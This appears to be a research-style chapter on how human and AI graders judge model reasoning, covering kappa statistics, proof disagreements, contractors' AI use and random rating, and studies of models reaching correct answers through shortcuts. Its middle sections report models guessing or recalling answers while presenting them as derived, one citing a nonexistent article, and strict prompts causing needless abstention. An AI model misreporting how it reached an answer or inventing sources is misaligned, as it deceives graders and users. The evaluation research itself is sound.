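A more reliable check is double grading, in which two people grade the same answer independently. If they disagree, someone else can review both verdicts and choose a final one, but agreement is informative only if it is measured before that review. Gohr and colleagues had one person mark all 65 solutions and two others mark half each, and then one author reviewed every disagreement. The final marks matched each grader's original marks much better than the graders had matched each other. Gohr and colleagues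 left out the figures for this closer match because the final marks were derived from the graders' own, which made it inevitable.

### Kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who both approve of most answers will often agree by accident. Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, corrects for this:

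kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each gave their usual proportion of "sound" and "unsound" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two graders read the same 100 derivations, each calls 80 sound, and they give the same verdict on 74. Their verdicts must divide as follows.

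| | Second grader: sound | Second grader: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: sound | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| First grader: unsound | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both graders would say "sound" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the derivations and "unsound" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. They actually agreed on 74%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The table shows why kappa is so low despite 74% agreement. The second grader accepted 13 of the 20 derivations that the first rejected, so they mostly disagree about which derivations are unsound, which is a problem if the purpose of grading is to find those derivations.

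Nader and colleagues use a common scale on which kappa below 0.4 is fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and 0.8 or more excellent. These labels are conventions, and "fair" seems generous for a value of 0.19.

Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts. If our two graders had again agreed on 74 derivations but had each called 50 sound, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.48. It's best to report the percentage agreement as well as kappa, and ideally the whole table. Neither number shows that the graders are right, since two people who share a misconception can agree perfectly.

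### How well people agree about reasoning

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, asked annotators to judge the reasoning that models wrote for multiple-choice questions, mostly on history, politics and general facts. The questions were in six languages, and the researchers translated the non-English responses into English. They removed the model's final answer, so annotators had to work out which option the reasoning supported or mark it as inconclusive. Two annotators agreed on this 80% of the time (kappa 0.70). They agreed less often on whether the reasoning was logically coherent (69.7%, kappa 0.39).

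Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement with these figures gives about 33% for choosing an answer and 50% for judging coherence, probably because annotators had more answers than coherence verdicts to choose from. This difference explains some of the gap in kappa, but the annotators also disagreed more often about coherence. With only 72 annotations, or 36 pairs if each annotator's judgement counts once, a handful of different verdicts would have changed the percentages noticeably.

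Agreement was lower still on the 65 undergraduate solutions. The graders marked them from 0 to 5 and gave the same mark to only 32.3%. Two graders choosing marks uniformly at random would match on about 17%. The graders were within one point on 72.3% of the solutions and differed by at least two points on the rest.

Teaching assistants at an American university agreed much more closely in *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). One graduate and one undergraduate assistant independently graded each of 30 submissions to a five-part proof question, using a detailed rubric with separate items for different levels of correctness. They chose the same item for the quality of the solution in 86.7% of cases and for the quality of the writing in 95.3%. Agreement ranged from 70% on one part of the question to 100% on another. Mahinpei and colleagues report no kappa for these grades.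 If most students got the easy parts right, much of this agreement may be due to chance.

The two studies also suggest that graders disagree for more than one reason. Gohr and colleagues compare their result with Moore's *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, in which four professors gave six student proofs marks out of ten. The professors differed mainly over how serious a mistake was, and less often because one of them had misjudged the proof. The teaching assistants, by contrast, often differed because one of them had missed an error. They had a rubric, which can set in advance how many marks to deduct for a mistake but can't ensure that a grader notices it, so a second reader is still worthwhile.

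Nader and colleagues tested graders on harder material, 11 graduate-level proof problems answered by five models. The three graders all had extensive experience of teaching and grading graduate mathematics, and each had a reference solution. They scored each proof as wrong, partly correct or complete, and then each turned their own scores into a verdict of correct or incorrect. The models answered every problem twice, once from the question alone and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The kappa values for each pair of graders were:

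| Graders | Question alone | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

These values are all higher than the 0.39 for logical coherence, even though the material was much more advanced. The reference solutions and the simple verdict at the end probably helped. "Is this proof correct?" is also a more definite question than "is this reasoning coherent?", which graders may interpret differently.

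But the same two graders' agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the models wrote out more of their working. The answers were much longer, and the graders said they had trouble finding the core argument in Gemini's. Partial scores also left room for disagreement, because two people who both thought a proof was half right could still give it opposite verdicts. With only 55 answers in each condition, some of the variation may be noise. An average across the three pairs (0.68 for the question alone and 0.61 for step-by-step answers) would hide most of the variation, so a developer should look at each pair separately.

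### Agreeing that an answer is wrong, but not why

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) found that graders' categories for why an answer failed can be much less reliable than their verdicts on the answer. This matters because knowing why an answer failed could help developers train the model. Misinterpreting a problem calls for different training from interpreting it correctly and then making a mistake.

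Beesetty studied a failure in which a model notices a necessary detail of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, it might mention that a rate changes halfway through and then calculate as if the rate were constant. An AI inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, examined the work of 12 models on school-style problems in 11 languages. Native speakers of each language then judged 179 of the same transcripts. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on whether the model had made this mistake (kappa 0.09).

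A second group of native speakers judged 142 of the transcripts and agreed with the first group fairly well, which suggests that the category is not too vague to use. Kappa between the two groups was 0.66 on the 121 transcripts for which the second group gave a definite verdict. This somewhat overstates the agreement because it leaves out the 21 transcripts that the second group marked as unclear.

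The main cause was a difference in instructions. People had received a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question, while the inspector had to look for several kinds of failure at once. When Beesetty gave the inspector the people's instructions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Human graders given different instructions would presumably also disagree, and a developer who saw only the low kappa might wrongly blame their expertise.

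Forcing each failure into a single category caused another problem. The inspector had found evidence of more than one kind of failure in half of the 1,546 failed answers, but software tested the categories in a fixed order and kept only the first that fitted. Changing only this order moved the share of failures in Beesetty's main category from 26% to 76%. A grading form that allows only one reason has the same weakness if people tend to tick the first that applies, so letting graders record several is safer.

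Disagreement can also reveal a faulty question. In one pair of problems, the inspector reported the dropped-detail failure about four times as often as people did. The Bengali and Chinese translations lacked a clause needed to reach the reference answer. The models had solved the problem as translated, but the inspector marked them down for ignoring the missing clause.

Sometimes an answer doesn't contain the information a grader needs. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four annotators to confirm whether models had given up on lines of reasoning that could still have succeeded. The annotators could rarely tell from the text alone, so the researchers also showed them a record of what the model had established up to that point. Better training would not have given the annotators that information. Nor would it give a grader the information needed to judge, from the answer alone,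 whether a model recalled it.

### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians a single supposed proof in undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and most of the possible explanations for the earlier disagreements (inexperienced graders, unclear instructions or long answers) don't apply here.

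Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When Inglis and colleagues showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof a reason others had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds, so they probably had not just overlooked a flaw. The researchers concluded that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

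*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) also argues that philosophers have exaggerated how readily mathematicians agree, citing differences in competence, outright mistakes and changes in standards over time. In contrast, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

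The results are compatible if experts disagree mainly about particular kinds of argument. Experts can reliably judge conventional proofs and clear mistakes, and a developer can reasonably treat those verdicts as ground truth. But one expert's verdict on a proof with a disputed gap is better understood as a report of that expert's own standard.

Adding graders does not entirely solve this. If 70% of qualified mathematicians would accept a proof, two chosen at random will agree about it only 58% of the time. A panel of three voting by majority will accept it 78% of the time, so the verdict still depends on who is on the panel. A panel of hundreds would nearly always accept it, but the 30% might still have a good reason to object. And if the company recruited mostly applied mathematicians, the majority view might change.

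It would help to ask graders separately whether any statement is false and whether the proof leaves out a step it needed to justify. These questions can have different answers, and Inglis and colleagues' result suggests that people who disagree about validity may agree about what the proof contains. The second question also requires a standard, so the instructions have to specify what a derivation may take for granted.

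Gohr and colleagues give a good example of this, a problem that asks for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. There are infinitely many primes, so at least one of these groups is infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the remainder-1 group, or 7 to each prime in the remainder-5 group, then gives infinitely many suitable multiples of 6. A different solution simply cites Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result which implies that both groups are infinite.

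Gohr and colleagues consider the second solution correct but inadmissible in an early undergraduate course. Two graders could agree that every line is correct, yet one could pass it as a valid proof and the other could fail it for using a theorem the course had not covered. Their choice of standard also affects how much readers can learn about recall from the grade, because the advanced solution takes its decisive fact from a known theorem, while the elementary one relies much less on known results.

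Another option is to ask experts for comparisons instead of verdicts. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to assess several proofs of the same proposition using comparative judgement, a method in which people repeatedly choose the better of two items. The mathematicians agreed extremely closely on which proofs explained the result best. This is encouraging because preference comparisons in training have the same form. However, a proof can explain an idea very well and still have a gap, and choosing the better of two proofs doesn't show whether either is sound. The format doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the InstructGPT contractors often disagreed.

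### Careless, mismatched and AI-assisted grading

All of these studies assume that graders read the answers and form their own judgement, but in commercial grading this is not always true. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught. Another admitted to it, saying they had felt no joy in the job and turned to AI for "a little boost". They shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

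Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, so the report shows that this happens but not how often. One document indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

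Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks completed very quickly. They may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers must not tell a contractor why they are suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide. They may not use AI themselves, even to translate or check grammar.

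The usual quality checks would not help much to detect graders' AI use, and might even make it look like good grading. A capable chatbot will catch many of the clear errors in seeded answers. Two graders who paste the same derivation into the same chatbot will probably get similar verdicts, so their kappa may well be higher than if they had both graded honestly. The developer would then be paying two experts for one model's opinion. If that model has memorised the same textbook solutions as the model under training, it may also miss an answer that recites one of them where it doesn't apply.

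A grader can also be honest and well qualified, but in the wrong subject. The Guardian's 2025 report on Google's raters, quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes thousands of people teaching chatbots the right responses in fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. An advanced degree covers a small part of one field. Outside it, an expert may be little better than an educated amateur at spotting a bad inference, and is much less likely to recognise a standard solution or a misquoted theorem. Matching graders to subjects when they join is not enough if their later tasks can come from any subject. A "not my field" button would be an easy way to let them decline tasks outside their expertise, provided that they do not lose pay by pressing it.

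Graders also need enough time to read the answers. Gemini's step-by-step answers in the graph theory study averaged 7,611 words, which take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, before the grader has checked anything. A limit of 15 minutes would force even a conscientious expert to skim. Beesetty left out most transcripts above a certain length and cut eight others short, which protected the reviewers but under-represented the model with the longest answers. Speed is also an unreliable sign of cheating, because a grader who finishes early may be using AI, skimming to meet a deadline or very good at the subject.

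Poor working conditions can also affect the grades. HR Grapevine reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they had been dismissed without warning in August 2025. Workers alleged that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Replacing that many raters at once means losing people who had learned to apply the instructions consistently.

Resentment may do more direct damage. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

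Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if honest graders choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1. If a tenth of the graders choose at random, A's share falls to about 71% and the gap to 0.89. If that tenth reverses the honest choices instead, the share is 68% and the gap 0.78. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less, so the contractor's doubt is reasonable for ordinary prompts with many raters. Seeded comparisons would also expose someone who always picks the worst answer. But in a specialised subject with only two or three qualified graders, one such person could account for a third or half of the judgements.

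## Grading the derivation as well as the answer

Even a careful expert will give a lucky guess full marks if the grading form covers only the final answer. School exam boards faced this problem long before chat models existed. Pearson Edexcel awards separate marks for method and accuracy in A-level mathematics, and an accuracy mark usually counts only if the student has earned the method mark it depends on. The Scottish board, SQA, normally gives no marks for a correct answer without working, but lets students use any mathematically correct method unless the question specifies or excludes one.

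Chat models nearly always show their working, so a grader learns little from checking that it is there. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied correct answers that models reached without the reasoning the question was meant to test.

### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues call this solution hacking, or taking a shortcut. By their definition, a solution is a shortcut if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability the question targets with a strategy that experts would not accept there. The strategy may find or confirm the answer, but the text contains no valid derivation that establishes it. The acceptable strategies can include methods quite different from the reference solution. To apply the definition, a grader asks three questions:

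- Does the suspect move replace a step that the question exists to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it bypass the targeted ability, or exercise that ability in an unexpected way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

One physics question asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length, to test whether the model could derive it from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck on the tension in the rope, decided to "recall known fact", and wrote that the rope forms a parabola, adding "I've seen this." It then gave a two-line justification. The answer was correct, so a grader who checked only the answer would give it full credit.

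The same technique can be a shortcut in one solution and legitimate in another, depending on what it is used for. Ren and colleagues distinguish the two cases roughly as follows.

| Technique | As a shortcut | In a legitimate role |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a candidate answer | Recalling or guessing an answer and checking that it fits, without ruling out others | Testing candidates where that is the accepted method and the check is conclusive |
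| Using a known result | Stating a formula as "known" where the question wants it derived | Citing an established theorem and applying it correctly |
| Looking at cases | Inferring a general rule from a few cases | Covering every case, or proving the rule |
| Computing numerically | Searching for a number where the question expects an analytical derivation | Checking a result already derived |
| Simplifying | Silently dropping a condition and solving the easier problem | Stating and justifying an approximation that the task permits |

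They also sorted the shortcuts into types. For each subject, the table below shows each type's share of the solutions flagged by their AI judge, which is described later.

| Type | What the solution does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer, often from memory, and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
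| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Enumeration | Tries possibilities until one fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Other | For example, solves a simpler problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

Guessed formulas and answers make up more than two-thirds of the shortcuts in every subject. Many of these are probably recalled, though a model can also guess a formula because it looks plausible or has the right units. The exact shares are uncertain because, when an expert and an earlier version of the judge both flagged a solution, they chose the same type of shortcut less than half the time (kappa 0.21). As in Beesetty's study, it was easier to agree that something had gone wrong than to agree on what it was.

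### Grading one derivation

Grading this way starts before the model answers, when the person setting the question writes down the step the question is meant to test. In the rope question, that step is getting from the law of elasticity to the shape. Some questions have no such step. An early version of Ren and colleagues' auditing prompt flagged 75.5% of the answers to a set of knowledge questions, even though recall was the right way to answer them.

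Next, the setter lists the acceptable methods for that step, preferably before seeing any answers. No list will be complete, so graders also need permission to accept a good method the setter didn't think of.

The grader then finds the step in the model's text and checks whether the text establishes it. Two chemistry solutions that both tested candidate compounds show what to look for. In the first, the model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation with one unknown from the data, tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the same equation to exclude the rivals. In the second, the model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that this is 81% thallium by mass, as the question required, but it didn't calculate the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. Experts would accept the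 first solution. The second is a shortcut, although two more lines of arithmetic would have improved it a lot.

Graders have to do some of the arithmetic themselves. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. An expert found the error by calculating, while an AI judge had accepted the claim without checking it.

Ren and colleagues wrote extra rules for their AI judge after studying its disagreements with the experts, and most of them would suit human graders too. Acknowledging a missing step does not supply it, and citing an equation from a paper does not count as deriving it. A failed check still counts as a failure if the model attributes it to rounding. But an honest mistake should not be graded as a shortcut, and the standard of rigour should match the level of the question.

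Finally, the grader records separate verdicts on the derivation and the answer, because a good derivation can also end in a wrong answer. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, scores the two separately. For some models, up to a quarter of the wrong answers followed a derivation that reached every milestone in the reference solution. A developer who saw only the answer scores might try to teach those models a method they already had.

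Developers collect verdicts on individual steps as training data, but looking for false steps is not enough to find shortcuts. A flawless numerical search, for example, is a shortcut with no false step. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on 226 correct answers. It found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the solutions that used shortcuts, and it flagged 53.0% of those that didn't because of local slips.

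### When a search is also a proof

One of Ren and colleagues' examples does not fit their definition. The question gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues label this a shortcut because the model used a local search instead of the intended number-theoretic derivation and verified only that its candidate matched the product.

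But matching the product is enough for the proof. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order, so if these six primes multiply to N, no other six primes can. The model had also tested the odd numbers in between, which shows that the primes are consecutive. If the calculations were right, the solution is sound, and the label marks a departure from the intended method.

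A similar point applies to the paper's opening illustration, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying numbers until it finds the roots. A quadratic has at most two roots, so a model that finds two different ones has found them all.

Under SQA's rule, the prime search would earn full marks unless the question had specified or excluded a method. That seems right if the purpose is to test whether a model can solve the problem. But a developer who wrote the question to practise a particular technique would reasonably want to know that the model avoided it. A grading form can serve both purposes if graders record separately whether the answer is correct, whether the text establishes it, and whether the solution used the targeted ability. The prime search would get yes, yes and no, and the elastic rope yes, no and no, a difference that a single "shortcut" label would hide.

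A derivation recited from memory, like the proof about odd numbers, would still get three yeses, because none of these entries records where the steps came from.

### The experts' labels

To find out how common shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues collected solutions to science and mathematics questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questions came from olympiad-level sources and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult benchmark. Twenty-one experts with PhDs in the relevant subjects labelled 300 of the solutions blind, following written guidelines, and later reviewed their own labels. The published counts cover 293 solutions, of which the experts called 103 (35.2%) shortcuts. The rate was 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics.

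Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. Experts who review their own labels can catch slips, but they won't discover that their standard is unusual. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on a simpler question in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Their 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs had a second judge, and the two judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5%. Agreement on shortcuts would probably be lower, because experts can differ both about whether a step is right and about which methods are acceptable.

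The 35.2% is also not a natural rate. Ren and colleagues wanted plenty of shortcuts to study, so they deliberately chose many solutions that an AI auditor had already flagged: 107 of the 300. They later corrected for this by estimating separately how many flagged and unflagged solutions were shortcuts. In physics, for example, the auditor had flagged about 13% of the three models' solutions. The experts confirmed 53.6% of the flagged solutions they saw and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the unflagged ones. The corrected rate is therefore

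0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87 ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. The corresponding estimates are about 37% for mathematics and 38% for chemistry. The chemistry figure is odd, because it is higher than the 33.0% in the enriched sample, and removing the enrichment ought to lower the rate. Ren and colleagues made the correction model by model, with only about 33 chemistry solutions from each, so the small numbers may be to blame.

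### Extending the labels with an AI judge

Experts could not label thousands of solutions, so Ren and colleagues built an AI judge, a panel of language models that grades another model's output. The panel consisted of the same three models, which saw the question and the solution but not the reference answer. Two votes were enough to flag a solution. No model voted on its own work, so flagging a panel member's solution required both of the others to agree.

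The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, a kappa of about 0.45. It caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 other solutions. In chemistry it caught fewer than half of the shortcuts, perhaps because finding one there often means doing the calculation that the model left out.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE problems. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the formal definition requires a right one. The comparison is also a little unfair, since only strong models attempted the easy problems, while weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 also attempted the harder sets. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version in each model family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

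Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. It was 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark among the hardest in the study, and 42% on the HLE mathematics questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that some kinds of answer are easier to guess and check than others. A whole number, for instance, is easier to search for than a formula.

They describe all of their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms. This doesn't follow when shortcuts are rarer than in the labelled sample. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were shortcuts, a panel with the same error rates would catch about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 152 of the other 900, so it would report 21% instead of 10%. The real panel flagged only 2.2% of easy problems, so it must raise far fewer false alarms on them. Its error rates evidently vary with the material, and the labelled sample contained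 unusually many suspicious cases. The rates are better treated as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues combine the verdicts on answers and derivations in a score called derivation-adjusted accuracy. It is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly without a shortcut:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are shortcuts)

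GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the competition and HLE questions correctly, but the panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers as lacking the derivation the question was meant to test. Its adjusted score is therefore 48.1 × (1 − 0.21), or 38.0%, about ten points lower. The table gives the results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
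|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The share of credited answers that the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of all eleven models, but Kimi K3 and Gemini rank above it on the adjusted score.

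Small differences between models mean little, partly because of the voting rule. Gemini was on the panel, so a solution of its own was flagged only if both other judges objected, whereas a solution by GPT-5.5 was flagged if any two of the three did. This probably made Gemini look somewhat better. The adjusted score also has the same flaw as with the six primes. If the panel flagged a sound but unintended solution, the model lost credit for a problem it had solved.

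To compare versions of the same model, Ren and colleagues avoided the voting problem by using a single judge from outside the model's family. The rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. Claude Opus improved from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the increase for Claude Opus is a reason not to assume that the rates have kept falling.

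### Forbidding shortcuts

A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to derive the answer properly. To find out, Ren and colleagues gave the three panel models hard questions again and told them not to take shortcuts. The models could write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of answering, because otherwise they might have disguised their guesses. Under the strictest instructions, a model had to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and abstain if any key step was a guess.

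| Instructions | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explain the grading rule | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that if models had been taking shortcuts on questions they could solve properly, forbidding the shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. It barely changed under the milder instructions and fell under the strictest, so the models probably could not have properly derived most of the flagged answers on these questions. On easier questions from competition mathematics, telling models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised the adjusted score from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

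The fall in accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3% overstates how much of the original score came from correct answers without sound derivations. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, by 3.4 points, so about two-fifths of the 8.2-point loss came from answers that the panel would have accepted. In physics, such answers made up nearly the whole loss, since accuracy fell by 6.9 points and adjusted accuracy by 5.8. The strictest instructions evidently made models give up on problems they could solve, and this happened much more with Claude Opus 4.7 than with Gemini.

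The milder instructions seem better because they cut the number of flagged solutions by more than two-fifths while losing almost no properly derived answers. They told the model that graders would judge how it reached the answer, and they allowed an exhaustive search where that was the intended method. Abstentions also save graders' time. Under both sets of instructions, abstentions far outnumbered the correct answers lost, so most of them probably replaced wrong answers.

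### The gap between answer scores and proof scores

In 2025, chat models were much better at finding answers than at proving them. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Two experts graded the solutions to each problem. The best model scored 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Leading models at the time rivalled top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. In the Olympiad solutions, the models often found a pattern in a few small cases and stated that it always held, which can be a good way to find a number but doesn't prove that the number is correct.

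Proof competitions also tend to be harder, which could explain part of the difference. Dekoninck and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 corpus by having judges read the proofs that accompanied correct final answers. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

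The best models have since closed the gap on competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the proofs of the 2026 USA olympiad, compared with 92.3% on a set of competitions that ask only for answers. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems in tests in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which gave no marks to a proof missing any essential step.

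Some models still score much lower on proofs than on final answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.3% on the answer-only competitions and 47.0% on the olympiad proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas a 2024 study found that it grew with model size.

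A model can give the correct short answer to a research question without proving it. One question in *Beyond Benchmarks* asks for the smallest fraction of points whose deletion can always break every loop in a network of arrows, if each point touches at most four arrows. The answer is 3/7. One network of seven points requires deleting three, so no smaller fraction is enough, but a full solution must also prove that 3/7 is enough for every other network. About one in ten attempts by models from around the end of 2025 gave 3/7 and found the right network, but none of them correctly proved that 3/7 is always enough. Some cited "known results" that were wrong, and one of the models cited an article that does not exist. A grader who followed the procedure above would mark these answers correct and the derivations incomplete.

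More recent models disclose such gaps more often. GPT-6 Astra got 13 questions wrong in the August 2026 set of research questions and presented all 13 answers as guesses. This makes grading easier, as long as the form has a place to record correct guesses.

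## Altering a question to test for recall

An altered question gives a grader something to compare a single sound answer with. It is a known question changed so that a recalled answer is wrong or recalled wording no longer matches. Suppose a model that reasons solves such versions 90% of the time, while a model that has only memorized the original solves them 10% of the time, by luck. A grader who starts out undecided and sees the model solve one version should put the odds at 9 to 1 for reasoning. Three solved versions raise the odds to 729 to 1, if the successes are independent. Two successes and one failure leave them at 9 to 1, so a grader who uses several versions can tolerate one failure.

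But this depends heavily on the 90% figure. If the change makes the question so hard that a reasoning model solves it only 30% of the time, one failure moves the odds to just 1.3 to 1 for recall, which is almost no evidence. It helps to read the wrong answers as well as count them.

| Change | A failure that suggests recall | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | The model gives the original answer | The new arithmetic is harder |
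| A condition that needs a new method | The model applies the original method | The new method is harder |
| "None of the other answers" becomes correct | The model misses the stored answer and picks a wrong option | The model avoids options of that kind |
| Invented people, places and dates | The model gives the real-world fact | Unfamiliar names are harder to follow |
| A changed law of nature | The model finds the published law and misses the change | The model collected too little data |

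### New names and numbers

The best-known early test is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark, GSM8K, into templates whose names and numbers a program can vary. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about a cook preparing shrimps. If she peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, then 90 shrimps take 15 minutes to peel and 30 to sauté, for a total of 45. If she instead peels 5 a minute, sautés 20 in 8 minutes and has 100 shrimps to prepare, the total is 60. A model that has only memorized the answer 45 will get the second version wrong.

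In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) recounts that the accuracy of models of that time fell by up to 65% in the GSM-Symbolic study when a question included one extra clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

Later models lose much less accuracy when only names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model settings, the newest being GPT-5.1. Accuracy was on average 2.4 percentage points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The loss ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 lost only 2.2 points at minimal effort, so extra reasoning did not reduce its loss.

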